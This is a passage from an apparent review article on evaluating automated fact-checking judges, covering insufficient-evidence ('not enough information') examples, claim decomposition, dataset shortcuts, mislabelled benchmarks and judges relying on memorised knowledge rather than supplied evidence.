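GPT-4o accepted about two thirds of the incomplete sets from EntailmentBank, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to memorised knowledge. Some of those acceptances are defensible, because EntailmentBank breaks its arguments into very small steps, such as "A hemisphere of earth is a kind of place", which a reader can fill in from an ordinary understanding of the words. GPT-4o rejected most of the incomplete sets from the other three sources, but it also rejected many complete ones.

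These models date from 2024, but newer ones also answer when evidence is insufficient and refuse when it is sufficient, even with explicit instructions on when to abstain. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) used questions such as when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year. If a passage about the film's 2019 award replaces the second, the evidence is still about *Parasite* and still contains a year, but not the right one. Twelve open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were instructed to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered 40–99% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 30% of those with sufficient evidence. Phi-4, which answered the fewest questions with insufficient evidence, also refused 18% of those with sufficient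 evidence.

A model that has to produce an answer may be more likely to guess than a judge that only checks a claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a judge, with instructions to reject a claim if any important part lacked support. The model approved 28 of the 198 claims that human annotators marked as unsupported (14%), and 26 with a higher setting for reasoning effort. These figures cover contradicted claims as well as claims with a missing part. The prompt also allowed only a label as output, so the figures don't establish how well the model would do if it could write out its reasoning.

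Models also report gaps that don't exist. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a model had to decide whether a text gave Metallica's earnings from its 2004 tour. On one run it concluded that the text gave only total earnings, and on another it found the tour figure, $43.1 million. *Knowing What's Missing* proposes having the model name the missing information and then check in a separate step whether the text really lacks it. If the model finds the information, the system treats the evidence as sufficient. To reduce the opposite error, *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) penalises a model during training if it keeps its verdict after the supporting evidence is removed.

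### Degraded evidence in several languages

Shah studied damaged evidence in English, German, Greek and Romanian, with 190 claims per language. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article from which a language model had removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, altering details in those sentences, or replacing sentences with unrelated ones. Each method affected either 40% or 70% of the relevant sentences.

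Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% with intact English evidence. Deleting the most similar sentences at the 40% level reduced the score to 56%. Altering them instead reduced it to 22%, and to 17% at the 70% level. With intact evidence, the model scored only 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Machine-translating the claims into English raised those scores to 64% and 51%, so the language caused much of the difficulty, not the evidence.

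These scores are hard to interpret as measures of judgement because Shah counts only "refuted" as correct. If a deletion removes the facts that refute a claim, a judge that switches to NEI is right but is marked wrong. A judge that follows altered evidence may also be marked wrong for reading it correctly. The German score of 70.5% on intact evidence is odd too, because it equals 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 German claims are labelled refuted. The score may therefore be the share of claims that the model classified as refuted. The experiment is better evidence that damaged articles change verdicts than that the new verdicts are wrong.

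### When every part has support but the claim does not

Many systems split a claim into smaller statements and check each one, which ought to make a missing fact easier to find. The prompt in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported text, gives the usual rule: if the document supports every part, it supports the claim. For a claim $c$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_n$, that rule is safe only if the parts together imply the claim:

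$$
c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n \models c.
$$

Splitting a claim can easily break this condition by dropping the link between two facts. *VeriTrail* (2025) uses the example "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". Suppose a system splits it into "Company X acquired two startups in 2020" and "Company X expanded into healthcare". One article might report the purchases and another the expansion, with neither connecting the two. Both parts have support, but the claim is NEI because the startups might have had nothing to do with healthcare. VeriTrail's own split avoids this by making the second part "these acquisitions were part of its expansion into healthcare".

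Refuting a claim depends less on how well it was split into parts than supporting it does. If the claim implies each part, evidence against any one part refutes the whole claim, even if the split lost a link between the parts.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information an existing tool loses when it splits chatbot answers into separate statements. Annotators examined 451 of these statements and found 12.7% of them incomplete, about half because a condition was missing. For example, the tool extracted a prediction that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery would have to disappear. The tool extracted about 25 statements per answer and missed an average of 1.24 facts about timing or cause.

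Even when splitting a claim into parts preserves all of its content, the support for those parts may come from passages that shouldn't be combined. Dey and Collomosse call this "patchwork aggregation" in *The Warrant Gap* (2026). In the Acme case, one passage might establish that Mira founded the company while another describes a different Mira, born in France. A system that checks the founder and the birthplace separately would accept both parts of the claim.

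Dey and Collomosse studied a common way of splitting claims, by who, what, when, where, why and how. A model looks for a quotation to fill each slot that applies to the claim, and the system combines the results into a verdict. They tested three small open models on four datasets, scoring only whether a claim was supported or not. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, splitting the claim was less accurate than asking for a verdict directly. The largest drop was for Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, where accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%.

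Their repair adds a step after the slots are full, in which the model returns to the whole claim, checks whether a quotation establishes or contradicts it, and revises the verdict accordingly. Across the ten combinations, this recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy. For Gemma on FEVER, the score rose back to 78.7%.

The loss of accuracy seems to come more from the fixed slots than from splitting itself. When Gemma split FEVER claims into as many simple statements as each needed, its accuracy was 93.3%, better than with direct verdicts. But the same kind of split was slightly worse than direct verdicts for Qwen3-4B on FEVER, and clearly worse on 5PILS, a dataset with several retrieved documents per claim.

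Accuracy can also hide missing evidence, because a judge may reach the right verdict while citing text that doesn't establish it. Dey and Collomosse therefore measure the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited text implies the claim, according to an entailment model. When Llama 3.1 8B gave direct verdicts on DP, the other dataset with retrieved documents, it was right 67.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts passed this test. The true share is probably higher, because the entailment model misses some verdicts that should pass. On FEVER and SciFact, where human labels allow a check, it confirmed only 79% of those verdicts, even though the evidence was a single clean sentence, and it wrongly confirmed 5.6% of the others.

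A further check compares the verdict with entailment scores for short stretches of the retrieved documents. It raised this share in 10 of 12 combinations, mainly by removing patchwork errors, but it can't repair a case in which the model quoted a passage about the wrong person and never extracted one about the right person.

Checking a claim only as a whole can also cause errors, because the checker may accept it when the evidence supports only some of its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) found that the most common error on SciFact was accepting a claim because most of its parts had support, even though the evidence contradicted one of them. Splitting the claim exposed the contradicted part. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly describes a model that left a multipart statement whole and accepted it on partial evidence.

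Larger models make this mistake too, and telling them to split the claim doesn't solve it. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on false scientific claims that get the most prominent detail right but misstate how several facts fit together. The evidence contradicts these claims, so they should be easier to reject than claims with a missing link. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of ordinary false claims about charts, but only 61% of this kind. Supplying a list of the relevant facts brought no consistent improvement, but explaining how the facts combined helped. When told to list every sub-claim and reject the whole claim if any lacked support, Gemini caught more of the false claims but also rejected more of the true ones. GPT-5.4 rejected 88% of the harder false claims about charts, but accepted only 56% of the true ones.

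## How examples of insufficient evidence are made

To make an example of a supported or refuted claim, a dataset maker pairs the claim with its reference evidence. A claim labelled "not enough information" (NEI) has no reference evidence, so someone has to find or build an evidence set that doesn't settle it. One of several methods is to remove a needed fact, as Atanasova and colleagues did for SufficientFacts. Each row below gives a correct NEI example for the claim that Acme's founder was born in France, but a judge could recognise some of them without weighing the evidence.

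| Evidence set | Example for the Acme claim | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Empty marker | The words "no evidence" | The text is always the same and very short |
| Unrelated passage | A description of a river in Peru | It shares almost no words with the claim |
| Near miss (a closely matching passage that misses the point) | A passage about another company, whose founder was born in France | None that is obvious |
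| Non-decisive text from a cited document | A sentence about Mira's education from her biography | It may come from a predictable place in the document |
| Multi-hop set with one fact removed | The two passages about Mira, without the one about Alder | The set may be shorter than usual |

### Evidence for FEVER's NEI claims

FEVER has no evidence for its NEI claims. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes the page and sentence fields for these claims as empty in the data files. To train their system on NEI claims, Thorne and colleagues tried substituting either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that their retriever ranked closest to the claim.

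In the full system, where the judge received whatever the retriever had found, the judge trained with NEI sentences from the closest page got 32.6% of claims right with complete evidence, compared with 23.5% for the one trained with random sentences. Random sentences are usually unrelated to the claim, so the second judge learned to associate NEI with unrelated text. It often labelled claims supported or refuted when the retrieved sentences were related but insufficient. Random sentences also make NEI easy to spot in testing. When the judge received reference evidence for the supported and refuted claims, its accuracy was 88.0% with random sentences and 80.8% with sentences from the closest page.

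When Schuster and colleagues trained models on FEVER to compare it with VitaminC, they drew NEI evidence from the article that best matched the claim's words. Because researchers choose this evidence differently, two papers can report accuracy on FEVER's NEI claims after testing models on quite different evidence. *SciFact-Open* (2022), an extension of SciFact to a larger collection, treats every abstract not marked as evidence for a claim as NEI by default. This takes little effort and includes the kind of abstract a real search returns, but any evidence the earlier search missed is wrongly labeled NEI.

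### Training on one construction and testing on another

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. Their protocol, NEI-CAP, adds two items to the usual claim $c$, evidence set $E$ and label $y$:

$$
x = (c, E, y, z, g).
$$

The construction variable $z$ records how the NEI evidence was produced, and $g$ groups the variants of a claim so that they are not split between the training and test data. The judge's input does not include either variable.

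The researchers built five versions of a test set from SciFact. Each has 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI). Only the evidence for the NEI claims differs between versions: empty markers, unrelated passages, near misses, non-decisive text from cited papers, or non-decisive text from predictable positions in a document. They then trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with one type of NEI evidence at a time. The table gives DeBERTa's F1 score for NEI.

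| Trained on | Empty markers | Predictable positions | Unrelated passages | Near misses | Cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty markers | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictable positions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated passages | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near misses | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited papers | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

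After training on empty markers, the judge classified every empty marker correctly but never correctly answered "not enough information" (NEI) on near misses or cited papers. Two similar models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, did the same in all five training runs.

Length probably explains much of the pattern. In the published averages, evidence for supported and refuted claims was about 265 tokens (words or parts of words) long, while an empty marker was 2 tokens and text from predictable positions was about 22. A judge that answers NEI whenever the evidence is short would do well on these two kinds but fail on near misses, which averaged about 225 tokens. Unrelated passages were also long, but they contained only about 9% of the claim's words, so a judge could recognize them by their low word overlap with the claim.

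An automatically built near miss might contain enough evidence to settle the claim, so two annotators checked 250 candidates drawn from the near misses and cited papers. They accepted 223 as NEI and classed 195 of those as hard, meaning related to the claim. The judge trained on empty markers recognised none of the 54 hard cases in the test data. It answered "supported" for 87% of them and gave NEI an average probability of 1.3%. Recall on these cases was 0.216 after training on unrelated passages, 0.679 after training on cited papers and 0.691 after training on near misses.

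With 54 cases, the true recall behind a score of zero could be as high as 0.066, which is still far below 0.691. The hard cases are less informative about evidence with one part missing, because annotators put only 31 of the 195 in that group.

The higher recall can also come with worse verdicts on supported and refuted claims. With the NEI score removed from macro-F1, the average for these two classes on the test set with near misses is about 0.49 for the judge trained on unrelated passages, 0.46 for the one trained on near misses and 0.28 for the one trained on cited papers. None of the three is a strong judge, and the last seems to have gained NEI recall partly by losing the ability to identify supported and refuted claims correctly.

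Human checking doesn't remove shortcuts either. Qiu and colleagues made a separate set of 114 human-checked cases, each using a non-decisive sentence from the paper that contained the reference evidence. DeBERTa trained on empty markers recognised 90% of these cases as insufficient, but none of the 54 in the other set. The evidence averaged 24 tokens in this set and 217 in the other, so the model may again have relied on length. RoBERTa trained on text from predictable positions recognised all 114, but when given the reference evidence for the same claims, it gave the correct decisive verdict less than 1% of the time.

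Smaller experiments on FEVER and HoVer gave the same result, though nobody checked their NEI examples by hand. One HoVer claim is that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. A judge trained on empty markers labeled this claim "supported" with a probability of 0.98 after one of the supporting facts was removed.

### Mixed training, and a model that already had the skill

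Real datasets may contain several kinds of NEI evidence, so Qiu and colleagues also trained judges on mixtures. The "easy" mixture combines empty markers, unrelated passages and predictable positions, and the "hard" one combines near misses and cited papers. They ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model that can judge claims from instructions alone.

| Judge | NEI evidence in training | Average NEI F1 on near misses and cited papers | Recall on the 54 checked cases |
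|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Easy mixture | 0.33 | 18% |
| DeBERTa | Hard mixture | 0.66 | 77% |
| DeBERTa | All five constructions | 0.80 | 92% |
| Qwen | No training on the task | 0.79 | 96% |
| Qwen | Empty markers only | 0.05 | 1% |
| Qwen | Hard mixture | 0.83 | 90% |
| Qwen | All five constructions | 0.82 | 86% |

Before any training on the task, Qwen recognised nearly all the checked cases. This was partly because it overused the NEI label, giving it to 45% of the claims in the five test sets when only 34% were NEI, and it seldom answered refuted. Training on 831 examples, 294 of them NEI claims with an empty marker as evidence, reduced its recall on the checked cases to 1%. The trained model recognised every empty marker, so a developer who tested it only on those would have seen an improvement.

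Training Qwen on all five constructions lowered its recall from 96% to 86% but made it a better judge overall. It answered NEI about as often as it should have, and its F1 for refuted claims rose from 0.53 to 0.80.

For DeBERTa, adding the easy constructions to the hard ones helped even on the hard tests. It did not help Qwen, whose training sets were all the same size. DeBERTa may therefore have improved because it had more examples, although Qiu and colleagues don't test this. They also planned to train Llama 3.1 8B, but dropped it because its NEI score changed by up to 0.22 when they reordered the possible labels. The evidence that fine-tuning can destroy this skill in an instruction-following model therefore comes from one fairly small model.

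### When the NEI label is wrong

Of the 250 candidates that the annotators checked, 27 (10.8%) were not NEI. The evidence supported the claim in 14 cases and refuted it in 13. Under the automatic labels, a judge's correct answers on these 27 would have counted as errors.

FEVER has wrong NEI labels too, some of which volunteers found after its competition. In *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a system that looks up facts in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and searches the web if that fails. They drew 150 FEVER claims labelled NEI for which the system had consistently found evidence, and asked two people whether that evidence was sufficient for the system's verdict. At least one of them said yes for more than 70% of the claims.

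That figure should be read with care. The two annotators agreed on 70.7% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.385, which together imply that both accepted the evidence for only about 46%. The sample also contains only claims for which the system had found something, so the rate for all of FEVER's NEI claims must be lower. The evidence could come from anywhere on the web, while FEVER's label concerns Wikipedia as it stood in 2017. The label can therefore be correct by FEVER's definition even when a web page settles the claim, but it is then a poor guide to what a system with web access should answer.

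Kolli and colleagues use the result to justify leaving NEI claims out of their main test, where their system was 93.1% accurate. With NEI claims included, its accuracy was 70.2%. Wrong labels can't fully explain that drop, because in the web search step the researchers prompt the language model to choose between supported and refuted, even if the search results are inconclusive. They acknowledge that the system has no proper way to handle missing evidence.

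Wrong NEI labels penalise good retrieval in particular. Suppose that available evidence settles a share $m$ of the claims labelled NEI, and that a system finds this evidence with probability $r$. If its judge never makes a mistake, the measured recall for NEI is

$$
\text{recall} = 1 - mr.
$$

With $m = 0.1$, a system that finds the evidence 90% of the time scores 91%, which is lower than the 98% scored by a worse system that finds it 20% of the time. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy on NEI claims that Pavlíček and colleagues saw when their system searched all of Wikipedia. A judge trained on the same labels learns to abstain even when it has enough evidence.

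Errors of this kind can change which model looks best. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, reduced to whether a document supports a statement. People inspected 344 examples in which a language model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that passed an automatic check. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples cut the number of unsupported statements from 869 to 693 and raised the number of supported ones from 872 to 897. Most of the wrong labels must therefore have marked supported statements as unsupported.

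After the corrections, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth place among nine. The method may favour large language models somewhat, because people reviewed only the errors that such models had flagged. However, Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that flagged the errors from the ranking.

### Predicting the verdict from the claim alone

The shortcuts above are in the evidence, but a judge can also find them in the claim. A classifier that reads only FEVER's claims gets about 62% of the labels right, and Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, looked for the reason. For each two-word phrase $w$ and label $l$, they computed

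$$
\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l) \cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)},
$$

which is high when the phrase is common and also much more frequent with that label than the label is overall. The top phrases for refuted claims include "did not", "yet to" and "failed to". In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the claims are refuted. Negation was an easy way for annotators to turn a true claim into a false one.

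NEI is harder to predict from a claim's wording than the other labels. Only 40% of the occurrences of its top phrase, "worked with", are in NEI claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results consistent with this. Given only the claim, RoBERTa reached 61.5% with all three labels and 79.1% with the NEI claims removed. Given the evidence too, it reached 88.9% and 92.2% respectively. A judge that has learned these phrases can still misjudge NEI claims, because it will lean towards refuted when it reads "did not", whether or not the evidence settles the claim.

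To test how far judges depend on such cues, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claims with their evidence and wrote a contradicting claim and evidence sentence for each. For example, they paired the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence that calls him English with the claim that he is American and a sentence that calls him American. Swapping the evidence sentences gives two refuted claims, so each claim is supported once and refuted once, and its wording alone doesn't reveal the answer. The classifier from the best system in the FEVER competition scored 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.7% on this set, where guessing would get 50%. Schuster and colleagues left out NEI claims on the grounds that they are easy to generate, but a judge learns little about sufficiency from the easy kinds, such as empty markers and random sentences.

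VitaminC applies the pairing idea on a scale large enough for training, using before-and-after sentences from Wikipedia edits. When a real edit allowed no outright contradiction, Schuster and colleagues labeled the sentence that leaves the claim open as NEI, which produced about 69,000 NEI pairs. In one pair, the claim is that John Stones won both the Premier League and the EFL Cup in 2018, but the sentence mentions only the Premier League. A classifier given only these claims, without the evidence, gets 50% right, no better than always answering "supported". The NEI evidence also shares more words with the claim, on average, than FEVER's does, so low word overlap is a less useful cue.

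Adding VitaminC to the training data made ALBERT more responsive to the evidence. Schuster and colleagues gave it FEVER claims with an evidence sentence altered to reverse the correct verdict. ALBERT changed its answer 56% of the time after training on FEVER alone, and 86% of the time after training on both datasets. These reversals were all between supported and refuted, so they test whether a judge uses the evidence, not whether it can detect that evidence is missing. VitaminC also pairs each claim with a single sentence of evidence, which leaves out multi-hop claims such as the Acme one.

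### What a benchmark should report

Ranking judges by a single score for "not enough information" (NEI) can put them in the wrong order. Averaged over the five SciFact test sets, DeBERTa's F1 for NEI is 0.74 after training on unrelated passages and 0.66 after training on near misses. But the version trained on unrelated passages recognised only 22% of the checked hard cases, while the version trained on near misses recognised 69%.

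Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score for each construction, including the worst, along with how the NEI examples came about and which ones people have checked. They also ask for:

- an audit of surface features such as evidence length and word overlap
- the rates at which the judge answers supported or refuted on insufficient evidence
- the model used and the data it was trained on.

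Evaluators want at least one easy type of insufficient-evidence example as a control and one hard type that people have checked. The hard examples should resemble what the system's own search returns when it fails, which might be a related abstract for a scientific claim or an incomplete set of passages for a multi-hop claim.

Their checklist doesn't cover evidence that a system finds but the annotators missed. Thorne and colleagues analyzed 961 errors by the original FEVER system and found that it had retrieved new, usable evidence for 210 of the claims. They suggest that people review such evidence after the automatic scoring. For NEI claims, a benchmark would also need to name the document collection and its date, so that a reviewer can tell a wrong label from evidence that was never in the collection.

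## Verdicts drawn from the model's memory

Even a benchmark with good NEI examples does not show whether a correct verdict came from the evidence or from the model's memory. Language models learn many facts in training, so a judge may have stored the answer before it reads any evidence. Papers call this memorised knowledge "parametric" because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

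A verdict depends on its evidence only if the judge would not reach it without that evidence. Suppose a judge reads a text $S$, gives a decisive verdict on a claim, and cites the sentences $E$ as its grounds. If the rest of $S$ does not settle the claim, the judge should answer "not enough information" (NEI) when it reads $S$ without $E$.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues give the example of the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", which one sentence in the document supports. They found that when such a sentence is removed, language models often keep their verdict and cite an unrelated sentence or none at all.

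### Why accuracy misses the problem

A judge can call a claim about where Queen formed "supported" because it read the answer in the document or because it had memorised it, and a benchmark gives it a point either way. How many points a judge can earn from memory varies between benchmarks. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on whether claims were supported or refuted, first without evidence and then with the reference evidence. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B.

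| Benchmark | Claim alone | With reference evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 58% | 63% |
| FEVEROUS | 62% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER (real claims about climate change) | 83% | 84% |

On Climate-FEVER, this model would lose about one point if it ignored the evidence. Memory doesn't explain all of the 83% score, because a claim's wording also gives hints. Label frequency also matters: based on the published recall figures, always choosing the more common label would score about 72%.

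Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same even when many verdicts change. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with names replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell from 71% to 68%, but the share of supported claims the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%, and the share of refuted claims it rejected rose from 85% to 94%. Two thirds of the claims were refuted, so the gain on those offset most of the loss on supported claims.

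Lu and Setiawan take the drop on supported claims as a sign that the model had been recalling how events turned out. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a claim without names is hard for anyone to check. In one case, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so the masked claim said that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person.

Their broader point about hindsight is persuasive, though. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A model tested on that claim today may have learned about the later debate in training. It can't have done so for a claim made this morning, so its benchmark score may overstate how well it will do on new claims. Evidence published after the claim has a similar effect. Including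 it raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 78% to 84%, and Lu and Setiawan attribute about half the gain to hindsight.

### Removing the evidence a judge cites

Deng and colleagues test dependence on evidence by removing it repeatedly, since one removal may leave other usable sentences in the text:

1. The judge reads a claim and a text, and returns a verdict with the sentences it relies on.
2. The researchers delete those sentences and ask for a new verdict.
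3. They repeat the second step until they have made four removals.

They used only claims with the reference label supported or refuted. Let $a_0$ be the judge's accuracy on the full text, and $a_r$ its accuracy after removal $r$, still measured against the original label. A low $a_r$ is good if the remaining text no longer settles the claims, because the judge should then be answering NEI. With $R$ removals, the three measures are

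$$
IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad ER = 1 - \frac{a_R}{a_0}, \qquad IO = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r.
$$

Immediate sensitivity (IS) is the share of the original accuracy lost with the first removal. End-state retention (ER) is the share lost by the last removal, and a high value is good despite the name. Ideal offset (IO) averages over all the removals.

Suppose a judge has an accuracy of 0.80 on the full text, then 0.40, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16 after the four removals. IS is 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, and ER is 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 0.80. The four later accuracies average 0.25, so IO is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

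IO makes inaccurate judges look better than they are, because it doesn't adjust for their starting accuracy. A judge that was right 40% of the time and never changed a verdict would have an IS and ER of zero but an IO of 0.60.

The next table gives the results on FEVER, with the measures as percentages. The accuracies after removal follow from the published IS and ER.

| Judge | Accuracy, full text | After first removal | After fourth removal | IS | ER | IO |
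|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that such judges rely more on memory than on the evidence. The table supports this better for some models than for others. Deleting sentences from a document leaves a model's memory intact, so if Gemini had kept its verdicts after the first removal mainly because of memory, the later removals should have made little difference. Instead, they reduced its accuracy from 20% to 1%. The first removal probably left usable evidence in the text, since Gemini's citations covered only 67% of the reference evidence sentences, and Llama's 69%. If two sentences are each sufficient and a judge cites only one,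 it is right to keep its verdict when that one is removed.

Verdicts that stay the same after all four removals are therefore better evidence that a model is drawing on memory than a low IS is. Llama and GPT-4o-mini gave many such verdicts, while Gemini and Qwen gave few.

Deng and colleagues also examined Llama's internal state. On three of their four datasets, removing evidence moved that state towards the one the model has when it reads the claim alone and judges from general knowledge. This adds little support for the idea that the model's verdicts come from memory. Removing evidence makes the input more like the claim alone, so some movement in that direction would be expected whatever the model based its verdict on.

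### Training with and without the evidence

The same paper proposes a training method called REAL, which turns each training claim into two examples. In one, the judge reads the full text $S$ and should return the correct label $l^*$ with the reference evidence $E^*$. In the other, it reads the text without that evidence, $S \setminus E^*$, and should return NEI and cite nothing. For a claim $c$, training minimises

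$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) \; - \; \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*).
$$

Each term is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so it does not penalise a model for answering correctly from memory. The second term penalises the model for keeping its verdict after the evidence is removed.

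This works only if all the evidence is deleted, but FEVER's annotators often recorded only enough to settle a claim. Deng and colleagues therefore used three language models to search each text for further evidence, and added the sentences that most of the models identified to the annotators' evidence.

Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER gave an accuracy of 96.18% but an IS of only 10.75. Even after four removals, this judge still gave the original label for about 86% of the claims. Paired training gave an accuracy of 95.66% and an IS of 99.06. Leftover evidence can't explain the difference, because the two judges cited almost the same share of the reference evidence, 85% and 86%.

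Memory may not explain much of it either. The researchers left out NEI claims, so the ordinary judge was apparently never trained on an example where NEI was the right answer. It could have learned to give a decisive verdict on anything. Many of those verdicts would still be correct, since RoBERTa, a much smaller model, gets 79% of FEVER's supported and refuted claims right from the claim alone. The comparison would have been fairer if the ordinary judge had also been trained on some NEI claims with related passages.

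The score of 99.06 also looks too good. The paired judge failed to cite about 14% of the reference evidence sentences, so the first removal must have left some claims with usable evidence. Yet the judge kept the correct verdict on fewer than 1% of claims. It may have learned to detect when text has been cut, for example when a Wikipedia article lacks its opening sentence. Intact texts that don't settle the claim would test this, but those are the NEI cases that the study excludes. The training also deletes all the evidence at once, so it includes no examples of partial evidence, such as two of the three Acme passages.

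Deng and colleagues then tested both judges on three datasets that they had not used in training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, paired | IS, ordinary | IS, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90.04% | 89.39% | 9.77 | 92.19 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91% | 88.90% | 9.24 | 92.64 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45% | 74.86% | 3.92 | 95.58 |

Paired training barely lowers the score on the first two datasets but lowers it by nearly ten points on Climate-FEVER. The evidence in Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, which may be harder to use than a continuous document. Llama 3.1 70B also did almost as well on this dataset without evidence as with it. The test has no NEI claims, so every abstention counts as an error, even if the sentences don't settle the claim. Some of the ten points may therefore come from correct verdicts that the ordinary judge reached without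 sufficient evidence.

A stricter measure gives credit only if the judge also cites at least one reference sentence. By that measure, the paired judge scored higher on Climate-FEVER, 68.69% against 61.85%. But a third version, trained with the extra evidence sentences and without the NEI examples, scored 74.86%. So the NEI examples lowered the score by about six points even on this measure.

### Tests on newer models

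The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small. Newer tests are more encouraging, though none repeats the four removals on the strongest models of 2026.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested judges that were given only passages written for other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a verdict other than "not enough information" (NEI) on 43 of 300 claims, compared with 203 when it had the reference evidence. The 27B version did so on 21 claims without the reference evidence and 146 with it. Most of the two models' non-NEI verdicts therefore depended on having that evidence.

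The verdicts that remained were too accurate to be guesses. Depending on the system, 63% to 81% of the verdicts given without the evidence matched the reference label, whereas giving every claim the same label would match at most 35%. These verdicts most likely came from memory, but the other passages were on related topics and may sometimes have been relevant to the claim. For both reasons, Pavlíček and colleagues don't count these verdicts as clear errors.

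Models abstain more readily when they have no text at all. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) gave two models claims from FEVER, FEVEROUS and SciFact with all the evidence removed. Qwen3-8B answered NEI every time, and Llama 3.1 8B gave either NEI or an invalid reply in all but one case. Yet in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the same Llama model kept more than half of its correct verdicts after the first removal. That experiment used different prompts and also left the model the rest of an article on the right subject. A developer who checks for reliance on memory only by sending claims without evidence could easily miss it.

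*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) includes an example much like the Acme claim. One passage says that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum, and another says that she was born in Bellhaven. Without the second passage, a language model trained to search for evidence gave the correct reply, that the text identified the founder but not her birthplace. The model responded correctly to 69% of all edits that changed what a text supported, compared with 92% of edits that only paraphrased it. Some of the edits that changed what a text supported altered a fact instead of removing one, so not all the failures came from the model filling a gap from memory.

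When a passage contradicts what a model has memorised, strong models mostly follow the passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the questions were about obscure subjects, so the models may not have memorised a firm answer to them.

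The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the conversation already contained the model's own answer. All five models tested were then more likely to keep their original answer if the subject was well known. Instructions had an even larger effect. The models followed the sentence almost every time when told to answer only from the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Fact-checkers therefore have reason to tell the judge to use only the evidence set, and not to ask for its opinion of the claim beforehand.

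These results only concern contradiction. A judge that follows every passage it reads could still fill in missing facts from memory.

### Evidence in a long text

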